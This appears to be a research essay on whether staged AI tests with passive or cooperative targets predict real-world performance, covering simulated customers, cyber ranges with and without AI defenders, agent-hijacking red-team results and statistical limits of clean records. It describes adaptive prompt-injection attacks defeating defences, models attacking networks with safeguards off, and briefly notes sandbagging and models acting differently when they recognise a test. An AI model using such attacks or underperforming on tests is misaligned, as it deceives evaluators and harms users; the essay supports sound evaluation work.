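# Whether Staged Exercises with Cooperative Targets Predict Real-World AI Performance

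## What is a staged test, and what would it have to predict?

Most of what anyone knows about an AI system before it goes into use comes from staged tests, in which the organisers arrange the setting, the task and everybody else who takes part. For example, a company that sells a customer-service chatbot tries it on simulated customers, and a government institute that wants to know whether a model can break into computer networks gives it a practice network to break into. In many staged tests the other participants do nothing to make the system fail, and sometimes they help it. People treat the results as forecasts when they use them to decide whether to release the system, buy it or restrict it. A test's predictive validity is how closely its result forecasts a later field result, which is a measurement taken while the system is working on real people, roads or networks.

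In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a forecast of this kind that went wrong. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. To supply training data, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot that carried the system. On the seventh day they played a game in which any Marine who touched the robot undetected would win. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two more crept up under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. The system detected none of the eight Marines who played. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) quotes Scharre's explanation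 that DARPA had trained the system to detect people walking, and none of the Marines simply walked.

The story is the recollection of one DARPA official, Phil Root, and it concerns an early prototype. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the next version exceeded expectations in a much harder setting. If the team had stopped on the sixth day and scored the prototype on Marines walking up to it openly, it would probably have done well. That score would have been accurate for those conditions, but it would have been a mistake to use it to predict how the prototype would do against Marines who were trying not to be seen.

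### From inert targets to adaptive opponents

Staged tests vary in how much the other side does in response to the system. At the low end is the inert target, which does nothing. Much security testing of AI uses inert targets. In a capture-the-flag task, the system has to break into a vulnerable machine to find a hidden string of text. A cyber range is larger, a simulated network for practising or testing attack and defence. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that its makers think would take a human about 20 hours. The UK AI Security Institute tested an Anthropic model on it in 2026, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company.

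A cooperative target makes the system's task easier, usually without anyone intending it to. The most common example is the simulated user, a language model that plays the customer or patient. In τ-bench, simulated airline passengers and shoppers are used to test customer-service agents, which are AI models that work toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as a booking database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people and kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode".

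An active opponent tries to make the system fail while the test runs. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) added AI defenders to practice networks where vulnerable machines normally "sit idle". The defenders hardened the machines, watched for intruders and responded to them. On one military-style network, the attacking agent captured all 16 machines when it was alone and none when a defender was present.

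An adaptive opponent also studies the particular system it faces and changes its approach in response. Testers usually supply such opponents through a red-team exercise, an arranged attempt by people or programs to make a system fail within agreed rules. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran one on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page so that an agent reading it will follow them. The strongest ready-made attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The red team then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some of the test's tasks and measuring them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, with the model and the kind of work unchanged.

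An adaptive opponent doesn't have to be good at the task itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts could also learn the strategy and win with it.

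The difference between active and adaptive is one of degree, since a defender that reads its logs and reacts is already adapting a little. A person or program can also move along the scale, as the Marines did when they were cooperative targets for six days and adaptive opponents on the seventh.

Many of these tests take place inside a sandbox, a bounded computing environment that limits what the tested system can reach and records what it does. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue in *AI Sandboxes* that a sandbox's value depends on whether its boundary lets people interpret the evidence, and that isolation alone gives it little value. They add that a sandbox result can support a claim about deployment but cannot prove it, and that how strongly it supports the claim depends on assumptions testers often leave unstated.

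### Four things a test might predict

"Predicting" performance in the field can mean several things, and a test can be good for one and useless for another.

In the most literal sense, a staged test predicts real-world performance if an agent that resolves 80% of staged requests also resolves about 80% of real ones. Helpful customers and idle defenders both raise the staged figure, so the choice of target affects this prediction most.

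A buyer choosing between two products may need only their ranking, not their level of performance. If a helpful target helps every system equally, the help cancels out and the better system still comes first. Some evidence suggests that rankings hold up better than levels. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried to predict agents' results on whole benchmarks from a subset of the tasks. Spearman's ρ measures agreement between two orderings, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for no relation. R² measures how well predicted scores match actual ones, with 1 for a perfect match. When the agents being predicted ran on a software framework absent from the earlier data, R² fell from 0.90 to 0.65 even with the best method of choosing tasks, while ρ stayed at 0.90 or above. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² fell below zero, so guessing the average score for every agent would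 have been more accurate, yet the predicted ordering was still nearly right. These results show that orderings survive a change of software framework, but both sides of the comparison are staged, so they don't directly show what happens when simulated customers are replaced by people.

Rankings can also change outside the test. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging agent tests by how well their rankings match those on cases outside the test, and they look back at a 149-team competition on industrial maintenance. Teams could see a public leaderboard, and the organisers also scored entries on a hidden evaluation. For planning tasks the two rankings agreed fairly well (ρ = 0.69 across 20 teams), although scores were an average of 11.3 points lower on the hidden evaluation. For execution tasks the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams. With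 so few teams the plausible range runs from about −0.64 to +0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat the figure as only suggestive. The hidden evaluation was also staged, so the order could change further in the field.

A ranking can also fail because the systems being ranked get the same score. The planning leaderboard had only eight distinct public scores for its 20 teams. The AI Security Institute expects that undefended networks will soon be too easy to tell the most capable models apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that were error-prone in actual use, although their benchmark scores had been similar to those of more reliable models.

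Developers care a great deal about whether a new version is better than the old one, and the hijacking tests show how a fixed test can mislead them about this. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The upgrade was much more robust than its predecessor against previously known attacks, so a developer who reran the old test would have seen clear progress. But the 81% figure is for the same upgrade. The upgrade may still have been safer than its predecessor against people who write new attacks, but finding out would require tailoring attacks to the old version with equal effort and comparing the two.

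A staged test would also have to predict the worst case, meaning the most damaging thing the system will do when someone looks hard for it. Averages are a poor guide to this. CAISI tested five hijacking tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom, and found an average success rate of 57% on a single attempt. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent try, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The lower figure means that some attacks worked most of the time and others hardly ever, however often the attacker repeated them. Whether the agent is safe to use depends on which attacks fall into each group. Attacks that stole large amounts of data succeeded less often than most, but they would do far more harm than an unwanted email.

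KataGo is the clearest case of a system that ranks well but fails in the worst case. Ordinary games against ordinary opponents correctly place it above every human player, but no number of such games would have uncovered the blunder. A worst-case result can also hide differences between models. In a later public competition, described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, which matters to anyone choosing among them. Attacks developed against the tougher models often worked on the weaker ones, while the reverse was much less common. A test that borrows its attacks from work on weak models will therefore tend to make strong models look more secure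 than they are.

### What a system can do, and which side it is on

A test may measure what a system can do (its capability) or what it tends to do when left to choose (its propensity). The practice-network results are about capability. The AI Security Institute explicitly told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The model's success is no evidence of whether it would break into a network while working on an unrelated job.

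Propensity is harder to stage, because it depends on so much besides the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) expresses this as B = f(M, S, C), where deployed behaviour B depends on the model's weights M, the surrounding software S (its instructions, memory and tools), and the context C, which includes the users, the task and whoever is supervising. A staged test fixes S and C at values the organisers picked. A simulated customer who never gets annoyed gives an agent no occasion to be curt, or to promise a refund it can't deliver to calm someone down, even though the agent might have those tendencies. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and it can underperform on one, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls sandbagging.

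Whether the system under test is attacking or defending also matters, because a passive opponent raises the score in both cases but with opposite consequences for safety. An attacking system can do more to an undefended network than to a defended one, so people who take its score at face value will overestimate the danger. They will underestimate it when the system has to withstand attack and the test includes no real attacker. For example, an agent that has read a thousand harmless emails without incident has provided almost no evidence of how it would handle an email written to hijack it.

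Successes and failures therefore carry different weights. An attacking agent that takes over an undefended network gives solid proof of a limited capability. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model it tested was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A defending system's failure is also solid evidence, and the attack that caused it may well work elsewhere. Its successes are weak evidence because they show only that it withstood the attackers who tried.

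The test can also understate what an attacker could do. Scores on The Last Ones were still rising when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), so an attacker with more tokens might have got further. On another range, which simulates industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the office-computer part, so the test didn't measure what it could do to the equipment. A network with no people on it also gives the model nobody to trick into giving up a password. The absence of defenders raises the score while these limits lower it, and nobody can tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

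### Why tests are staged at all

Testers keep using passive targets despite this distortion partly because they cost less. By Ndzomga's figures, a run of τ-bench's airline tasks costs a median of about $22 in model fees, though a run of GAIA, a benchmark of general assistance tasks, can reach $2,829. Human participants add recruitment and scheduling costs to the model fees, and Zhou and colleagues needed 451 participants to cover 165 tasks three times. Hiring a skilled human defender for every run of a practice network would cost even more.

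The scientific reason to stage a test is repeatability. Two systems can face the same task from the same starting point, so a difference in their results is more likely to come from the systems. Real customers bring different problems every day, which makes results harder to compare. An opponent who adapts is more realistic but makes the comparison less fair, because what they learn from the first system prepares them for the second. Singh and colleagues warn that stable settings make a result repeatable inside the sandbox but do not show that it will transfer outside.

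Some tests have to be staged for safety, whatever the budget. Nobody can responsibly use real children to test whether a car brakes for them, or a real hospital to test whether an agent can cripple its network. Singh and colleagues lay out a sequence of stages that starts with fixed question sets and moves through simulation, real software and real hardware to supervised field trials and monitoring after release. Each stage drops a simplifying assumption and adds a new risk, and from the hardware stage on, a failure can do physical damage. They don't treat the later stages as simply better. Evaluators may learn much more about attacks from a cyber range than from a field trial in which no one happens to attack.

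The last reason is that evaluators can get access to a model before its release. In the United States, CAISI has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. In June 2026 a presidential order set up a voluntary framework under which the government can test frontier models. An unreleased model has no ordinary users and no field record, so whoever decides on its release must rely on staged results or on the field record of an earlier model, which may behave differently.

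## When does a test result carry over to another setting?

External validity is the extent to which a finding from one setting holds in another. Doctors rely on it when they use a trial from one city to guide treatment in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) write in *External Validity* that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They complain that most writing on the subject lists threats, meaning things that might go wrong, and rarely says what would have to be true for a result to carry over.

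A simple example is a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well on people of the same age in both cities, researchers can estimate its average effect in New York by taking the Los Angeles result for each age group and weighting it by that group's share of New York's population. The same method can be used to forecast real-world performance from a staged test.

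### Reweighting for a different mix of cases

In its simplest form, Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula is:

P*(y) = Σ_z P(y | z) P*(z)

Here y means that the system succeeds, and z is the type of case it faces. P(y | z) is the success rate that testers measured on cases of type z. P*(z) is the share of field cases of type z, where the asterisk marks the field. Σ_z means the sum over all types. The result, P*(y), is the predicted success rate in the field.

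Suppose a customer-service agent resolves 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, and real customers bring more hard requests than the test did:

| Type of request | Success rate | Share of test | Share of field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Hard | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Overall success | | 80% | 55% |

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of one type of request and 40% of another, both in the test and in the field. If the first type makes up 80% of requests in the test but only 30% in the field, the test score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, and the field forecast is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%. The whole drop comes from the different mix of requests, so anyone who knows the field mix can predict it without running another test.

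This works only if cases of the same type have the same success rate in both settings. That is a lot to assume when the customers are simulated. A request that is easy when a program states every detail at once may be harder when it comes from a person who has to look for the booking number.

Every type of case in the field must also appear in the test, a condition that *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) calls positivity. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) notes that studies can violate this condition when some people are hard to recruit or reach. A small gap has a limited effect on an average success rate. If the test left out a type of request that makes up 10% of field requests, and the agent resolves 55% of the rest, its overall success rate is between 49.5% and 59.5%. The gap matters much more if the missing 10% are the cases where a mistake is dangerous.

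The choice of z matters too. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. In their example, proficiency is correlated with age but doesn't change the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers reach a given level of proficiency at a different age, people with the same score in the two cities will respond differently, and reweighting by score will give the wrong answer. A tester who sorts requests by length could make the same mistake. Simulated customers might send short messages because their problems are simple, while real customers might send them because they have left out important details.

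Sometimes the system itself changes the mix of cases. A curt agent makes customers angry, so the share of angry customers depends partly on which agent the company installs. Weights based on records from before the installation are then wrong. The correct weights are P*(z | do(x)) in Pearl and Bareinboim's notation, which is the mix of cases z that arises once the company installs system x.

### When an opponent chooses the cases

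An adaptive opponent is an extreme case of this problem, because the mix of attacks depends on the defence. For example, a filter might screen emails for hidden instructions before an agent reads them. In a staged test, the filter blocks 99% of plain commands, 98% of commands in a foreign language, and 60% of commands disguised as a step in the user's own task. With equal numbers of each, it blocks 85.7% overall.

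The transport formula would handle any change in the mix if attackers had fixed habits. But an opponent who knows about the disguised commands will send only those, so the filter's success rate falls to 60%. If the opponent sends ten, and the filter has an independent 60% chance of stopping each, it stops all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Using the average success rate instead would give 21%.

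The opponent doesn't need to know the weakness beforehand. They can send one attack of each kind. At least one gets through 42% of the time, and which one gets through is a clue about what to send next.

The figure for ten attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. If the filter always classifies the same text the same way, ten copies of one disguised command are no more likely to get through than one copy, and the filter stops all ten 60% of the time. For ten rewordings of the command, the figure would probably fall between 60% and the figure for independent attempts.

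Real defences show gaps at least this large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low failure rates against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. To save money, the adaptive attacks were run only on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so 50% may be too high for the full set.

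Security analysts debated this problem well before language models existed. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) object to assigning fixed probabilities to terrorist attacks, as engineers do to equipment failures. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, and picks the one in the middle. The two attacks the experts ranked most likely now have no chance of happening. In a reply to critics, Brown and Cox add that such an estimate can be less accurate than a random guess.

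Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do research too. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, so a defender who expects B spends the whole budget on stopping it. But the attacker can check whether B would work before choosing it, and 40% of the time will find that it wouldn't and switch to A. With the example's casualty figures, splitting the budget saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for guarding only against B.

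Brown and Cox recommend listing every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the least bad worst result across that list. For the email filter, that means planning around 60% unless the defender has good reason to think opponents can't write disguised commands. This may be too cautious if disguised commands are hard to write or do little harm, or not cautious enough if an untested kind of attack gets through more often.

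### Detection over many steps

Small detection risks also add up over an attack. If each of n steps carries a detection risk p, the chance of getting through all of them unnoticed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If The Last Ones, the 32-step practice network, had a defender with a 2% chance of catching the intruder at each step, 52% of runs would stay undetected. At 5% per step, 19% would. Real defenders can also block attacks and repair systems, so their measured effect may be larger.

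*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses the same mathematics to explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. If every step carries some chance of ending the attempt, success declines exponentially with length, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

The calculation assumes that the risk of detection is the same at every step and on every network, and that getting past one step doesn't change the risk at the next. Suppose instead that half the networks have no working alarms, while defenders on the other half catch 10% of steps. The average is still 5% per step, but 52% of runs go undetected rather than 19%, because every run on an unwatched network gets through. A uniform 2% risk would also produce 52%, so the tester can't tell the two situations apart from the overall figure.

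Some researchers had concluded from how success falls with task length that an agent's risk of failure declines as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves in general that the same curve can come from tasks that each have a constant risk, provided some are riskier than others. Repeated runs on the same task help to separate the two explanations. If an agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, much of the variation in outcomes must come from differences between tasks.

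Dependence can also work against the attacker, since one alarm may lead the defenders to watch everything more closely. A step's difficulty may also depend on the length of the whole task. Zhao ran four experiments on two open models, doubling the number of steps in a task and comparing accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version in all four experiments, and the largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. So a per-step rate measured in a short exercise may not hold in a long one.

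### What a clean record shows

A test often produces no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide to planning early medical trials, gives the exact formula, which for a 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. One hundred trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3%, and a thousand give about 0.3%.

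*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. By that method, a model with no failures in a thousand trials could still fail 3,000 times in a million queries if its failure rate is as high as the bound allows. The actual rate could be lower, and could well be zero.

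The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 30 of a thousand clean trials involved angry customers, the upper bound on the failure rate with angry customers is 10%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean record should change someone's mind. If a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in a test, that result is about 14 times more likely if its true compliance rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times more likely at 0.05% than at 0.1%. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half of it, even 100,000 clean trials can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are big enough for common harms but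 far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Fatal road crashes present the same problem, because they are so rare that a clean record must cover an enormous distance to be strong evidence.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent. A thousand prompts made by rewording 50 requests may be worth little more than 50 trials, and 50 clean trials give an upper bound of 6%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 clean independent trials would give. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) raises this concern about SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in existing software projects. Tasks from one project share a codebase, which can push their results up or down together. The paper suggests recalculating the uncertainty by redrawing whole projects at random instead of single tasks, and checking whether the conclusions change.

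A clean record also depends on how hard anyone looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers checked for side effects when a study reports none. The rule of three cannot bound the failure rate against an adaptive opponent, because the opponent's attacks are not drawn from the same set of cases as the tests.

### Is a claim only as strong as its weakest assumption?

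A forecast from a staged test usually depends on several assumptions at once. Singh and colleagues, whose June 2026 work on sandboxes came up earlier, propose a rule for combining them. Reviewers grade the evidence on up to fifteen dimensions, including timing, containment and the realism of sensors, as absent, weak, moderate or strong. They then pick out the dimensions that the claim cannot do without. The claim's grade can be no higher than the lowest grade among those:

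L(D) = min e(d), over every d in Rel(D)

D is the claim about deployment, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions where one failure would be enough to invalidate the claim, e(d) is the grade for dimension d, and L(D) is the highest grade the claim can receive.

One of their worked cases is an agent that completes most of its tasks on imitation websites with imitation tools. The records are complete and anyone can rerun the test, so two dimensions get a strong grade. But the test provides no evidence that permission limits would hold on real accounts. The claim that the agent can safely use real accounts therefore gets the grade "absent", and running another thousand tasks wouldn't raise it. The narrower claim, that the agent completes tasks with the tools it had in the sandbox, is unaffected.

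The rule is a good defence against impressive but irrelevant evidence, but it is too strict when the weak assumption can't affect the answer much. Suppose the test left out a type of request that makes up 2% of field cases. If covering every type counts as necessary, the forecast of average success gets the grade "absent", even though the omission can't change the average by more than two percentage points. The same strictness would be right for a claim about the worst case, because the worst case might lie in that 2%.

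A reviewer who automatically marks down a claim because its test was unrealistic can discard good evidence when the direction of the error is known. If an agent fails with unusually helpful simulated customers, the customers' lack of realism is no reason to doubt that the agent will struggle with real ones.

A similar issue arises when a system has two separate safeguards. A robot arm might have a poorly tested vision system and a well-tested mechanical stop that limits its force. If the stop is enough to prevent injury by itself, the poor testing of the vision system need not limit the claim that the arm won't crush anyone. Singh and colleagues therefore remove the vision system from the necessary set, provided that the stop doesn't rely on the same sensors. A careful reviewer could treat the other two cases in much the same way. But most of the judgement then goes into choosing the set,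 and two reviewers who choose differently can apply the rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

The rule is too lenient in another respect. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a care robot with three layers of protection that work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. If all three have to work and nobody knows how their failures overlap, the guaranteed rate is only 77%, because the failures (5%, 10% and 8%) could all happen on different occasions. The weakest layer alone would suggest 90%. Singh and colleagues use grades rather than probabilities, and they warn that even a full set of strong grades doesn't prove a claim. Still, the rule gives the same cap to a claim that rests on six moderate assumptions as to one that rests on a single moderate assumption, and the first is probably shakier.

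### How a test can score a system too low

So far most of the errors have made systems look better than they are, but staged tests can also understate what a system will do in the field. Kaur notes that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting the harm, and the scoring, so testers can change the rate without changing the model. The same is true of success rates.

When testers stop a run at a two-hour time limit and count it as a failure, they have shown only that the agent hadn't finished by then. The same is true when a run hits a limit on money or tokens, such as the token limit on The Last Ones.

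The number of attempts matters just as much. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on one try will succeed at least once in ten independent tries 65% of the time. The better forecast depends on the job. An attacker who can keep trying needs to get in only once, so the single-try score badly understates the danger. A customer with a cancelled flight may give the agent only one chance, so the single-try score is the better forecast in that case.

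An agent may also have fewer tools in the test than in use. If testers withhold web access for safety, an agent that would normally look up a software manual has to work from memory. Its score is then accurate for an agent without web access, which may not be the version that is sold.

Some tasks are impossible because of a missing file, a broken server or a wrong answer key. If a fifth of the tasks are like this, a perfect agent scores 80%, and an agent that solves 90% of the workable tasks scores 72%. Broken tasks also shrink the differences between systems. An agent that solves 60% of the workable tasks scores 48%, so the 30-point gap between these two agents on workable tasks becomes a 24-point gap in their scores.

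These errors can cancel out. An undefended network might double an attacking agent's success rate while a tight time limit halves it, so its score happens to match its real-world performance. But a faster model would not be held back by the time limit and would still benefit from the lack of defenders, so the same test would overstate what it can do.

In the laboratory, testers can fix many of the faults that lower scores. They can raise the time limit until the score stops improving, supply the tools the product will have, and ask a person to complete every task before an agent tries it.

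## How much does an active defender change an attacking agent's results?

Adding a defender to a practice network is harder than raising a time limit, because somebody has to build or hire the defender, and the attacker's score then depends on how good the defender is. Several studies in 2025 and 2026 used AI agents as defenders. Their effect ranged from none to stopping the attack completely, depending on the network and the defender.

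### Harder networks with nobody responding

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started with weak networks and strengthened them before adding defenders. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished the industrial range where the earlier version had got stuck. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain part of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones.

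AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The controls include a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it:

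| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Because GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, the formula for records with no failures puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 22%.

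Zero Energy still had no active defender. The endpoint protection reacted automatically, but no person or AI investigated alarms or changed the network in response. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions the public can use. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further caveats from AISI's technical report. The most serious is a router configuration error that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs therefore don't show how often the models would have succeeded from the starting point AISI intended.

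Some other differences from a real company made the network easier to attack. AISI turned off one set of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network also had no real users or neglected old equipment, which probably made it harder to attack, since both can give an attacker openings. AISI also thought a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the agent's results.

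A security team would probably have hurt the slower of the two successful models more. Suppose the team had a 5% chance each hour of stopping the intruder. A run of 15.4 hours would then succeed about 45% of the time, and a run of 42.6 hours about 11%. Both models have perfect scores on Zero Energy because it had no defenders who could stop the slower one during its extra hours.

A separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that skill at breaking in and skill at avoiding defences can improve at different rates. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If other models follow the same pattern, tests on unmonitored networks will increasingly overstate what new models can do on monitored ones. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was unable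 to attack "fully hardened targets" successfully. It did solve Zero Energy, which AISI had also hardened, so "hardened" evidently covers very different levels of protection.

### The same networks with and without a defender

The clearest way to measure a defender's effect is to run the same attacker on the same network with and without the defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches et al., April 2026) made this comparison, always with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own computers. Either defender could change passwords, add firewall rules, stop suspicious programs and isolate machines.

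They began with two networks from MHBench, an open-source set of practice networks, and gave the attacker an hour to collect hidden flags. They tried three ways of placing the defenders. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker collected:

| Placement of defenders | 6-machine network | 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 flags | 20 of 30 flags |
| One defender on a single important machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
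| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding one machine achieved little, because the attacker could use other machines with the same weakness. In one of these runs it collected 21 flags, one more than with no defender, so differences of about one flag are probably noise. Guarding every machine stopped the attack completely. On the larger network, the central defender stopped it for $1.31 in model fees, while 30 separate defenders cost $63. The smaller model did as well as Opus 4.6 when it guarded every machine.

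An active defender cut the attacker's score from 100% to 0% on the small network and from 67% to 0% on the large one, where the attacker had collected only 20 of the 30 flags without a defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the result as a fall from 100% to 0% on both networks.

On the large network, the defenders held the attacker to zero flags by setting the firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. They finished their initial hardening in 3 to 15 minutes, while an unopposed attacker needed at least 22 minutes to collect its first flag. The attacker therefore never faced a defended network that still worked, so the result doesn't show how well it would do against one. Taking the servers offline would stop an online shop from serving customers, but the exercise didn't penalize the defenders for it because the score counted only flags.

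The larger tests used two networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for military, government and business clients. One modelled a technology company and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, with a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools.

The second is the military-style network, where the attacker took 16 machines when undefended but none against a defender. The defender, running Opus 4.6, detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. But the undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take all 16 machines, while the defended run lasted just under seven hours. In undefended sessions of 4 to 11.5 hours, the attacker took three to eight machines. Against that fairer baseline, the defender's apparent effect is smaller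 but still large.

The defender may not be the only reason for that result either. When alias2-mini defended the same network, the attacker again took nothing, even though alias2-mini had put its firewall rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this to protections the network already had, including strong passwords and limits on login attempts. Those protections can't be the whole explanation, because an attacker facing no defender took three machines in its first session of about four hours. Some of the difference may be luck, and one run per defender is too few to tell how much.

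On the technology company's network, the Opus 4.6 defender cut the number of machines taken from 11 of 13 to 6, a 45% reduction, and the attack took about 12 hours instead of 4. The attacker still gained control of the whole domain, the system that manages the company's accounts and computers, partly because the defender had left factory passwords on the monitoring tools. The 45% reduction is measured against one of two undefended runs. In the other, during which some workstations crashed, the attacker took 6 machines, the same number as with the defender.

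Early detection can make little difference, as the smaller defender's results on this network show. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but the times they give, about 20 minutes and about two hours, make it roughly six times faster. Alias2-mini also removed malware that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it didn't change the network's passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines in under five hours, almost exactly matching its better run without a defender.

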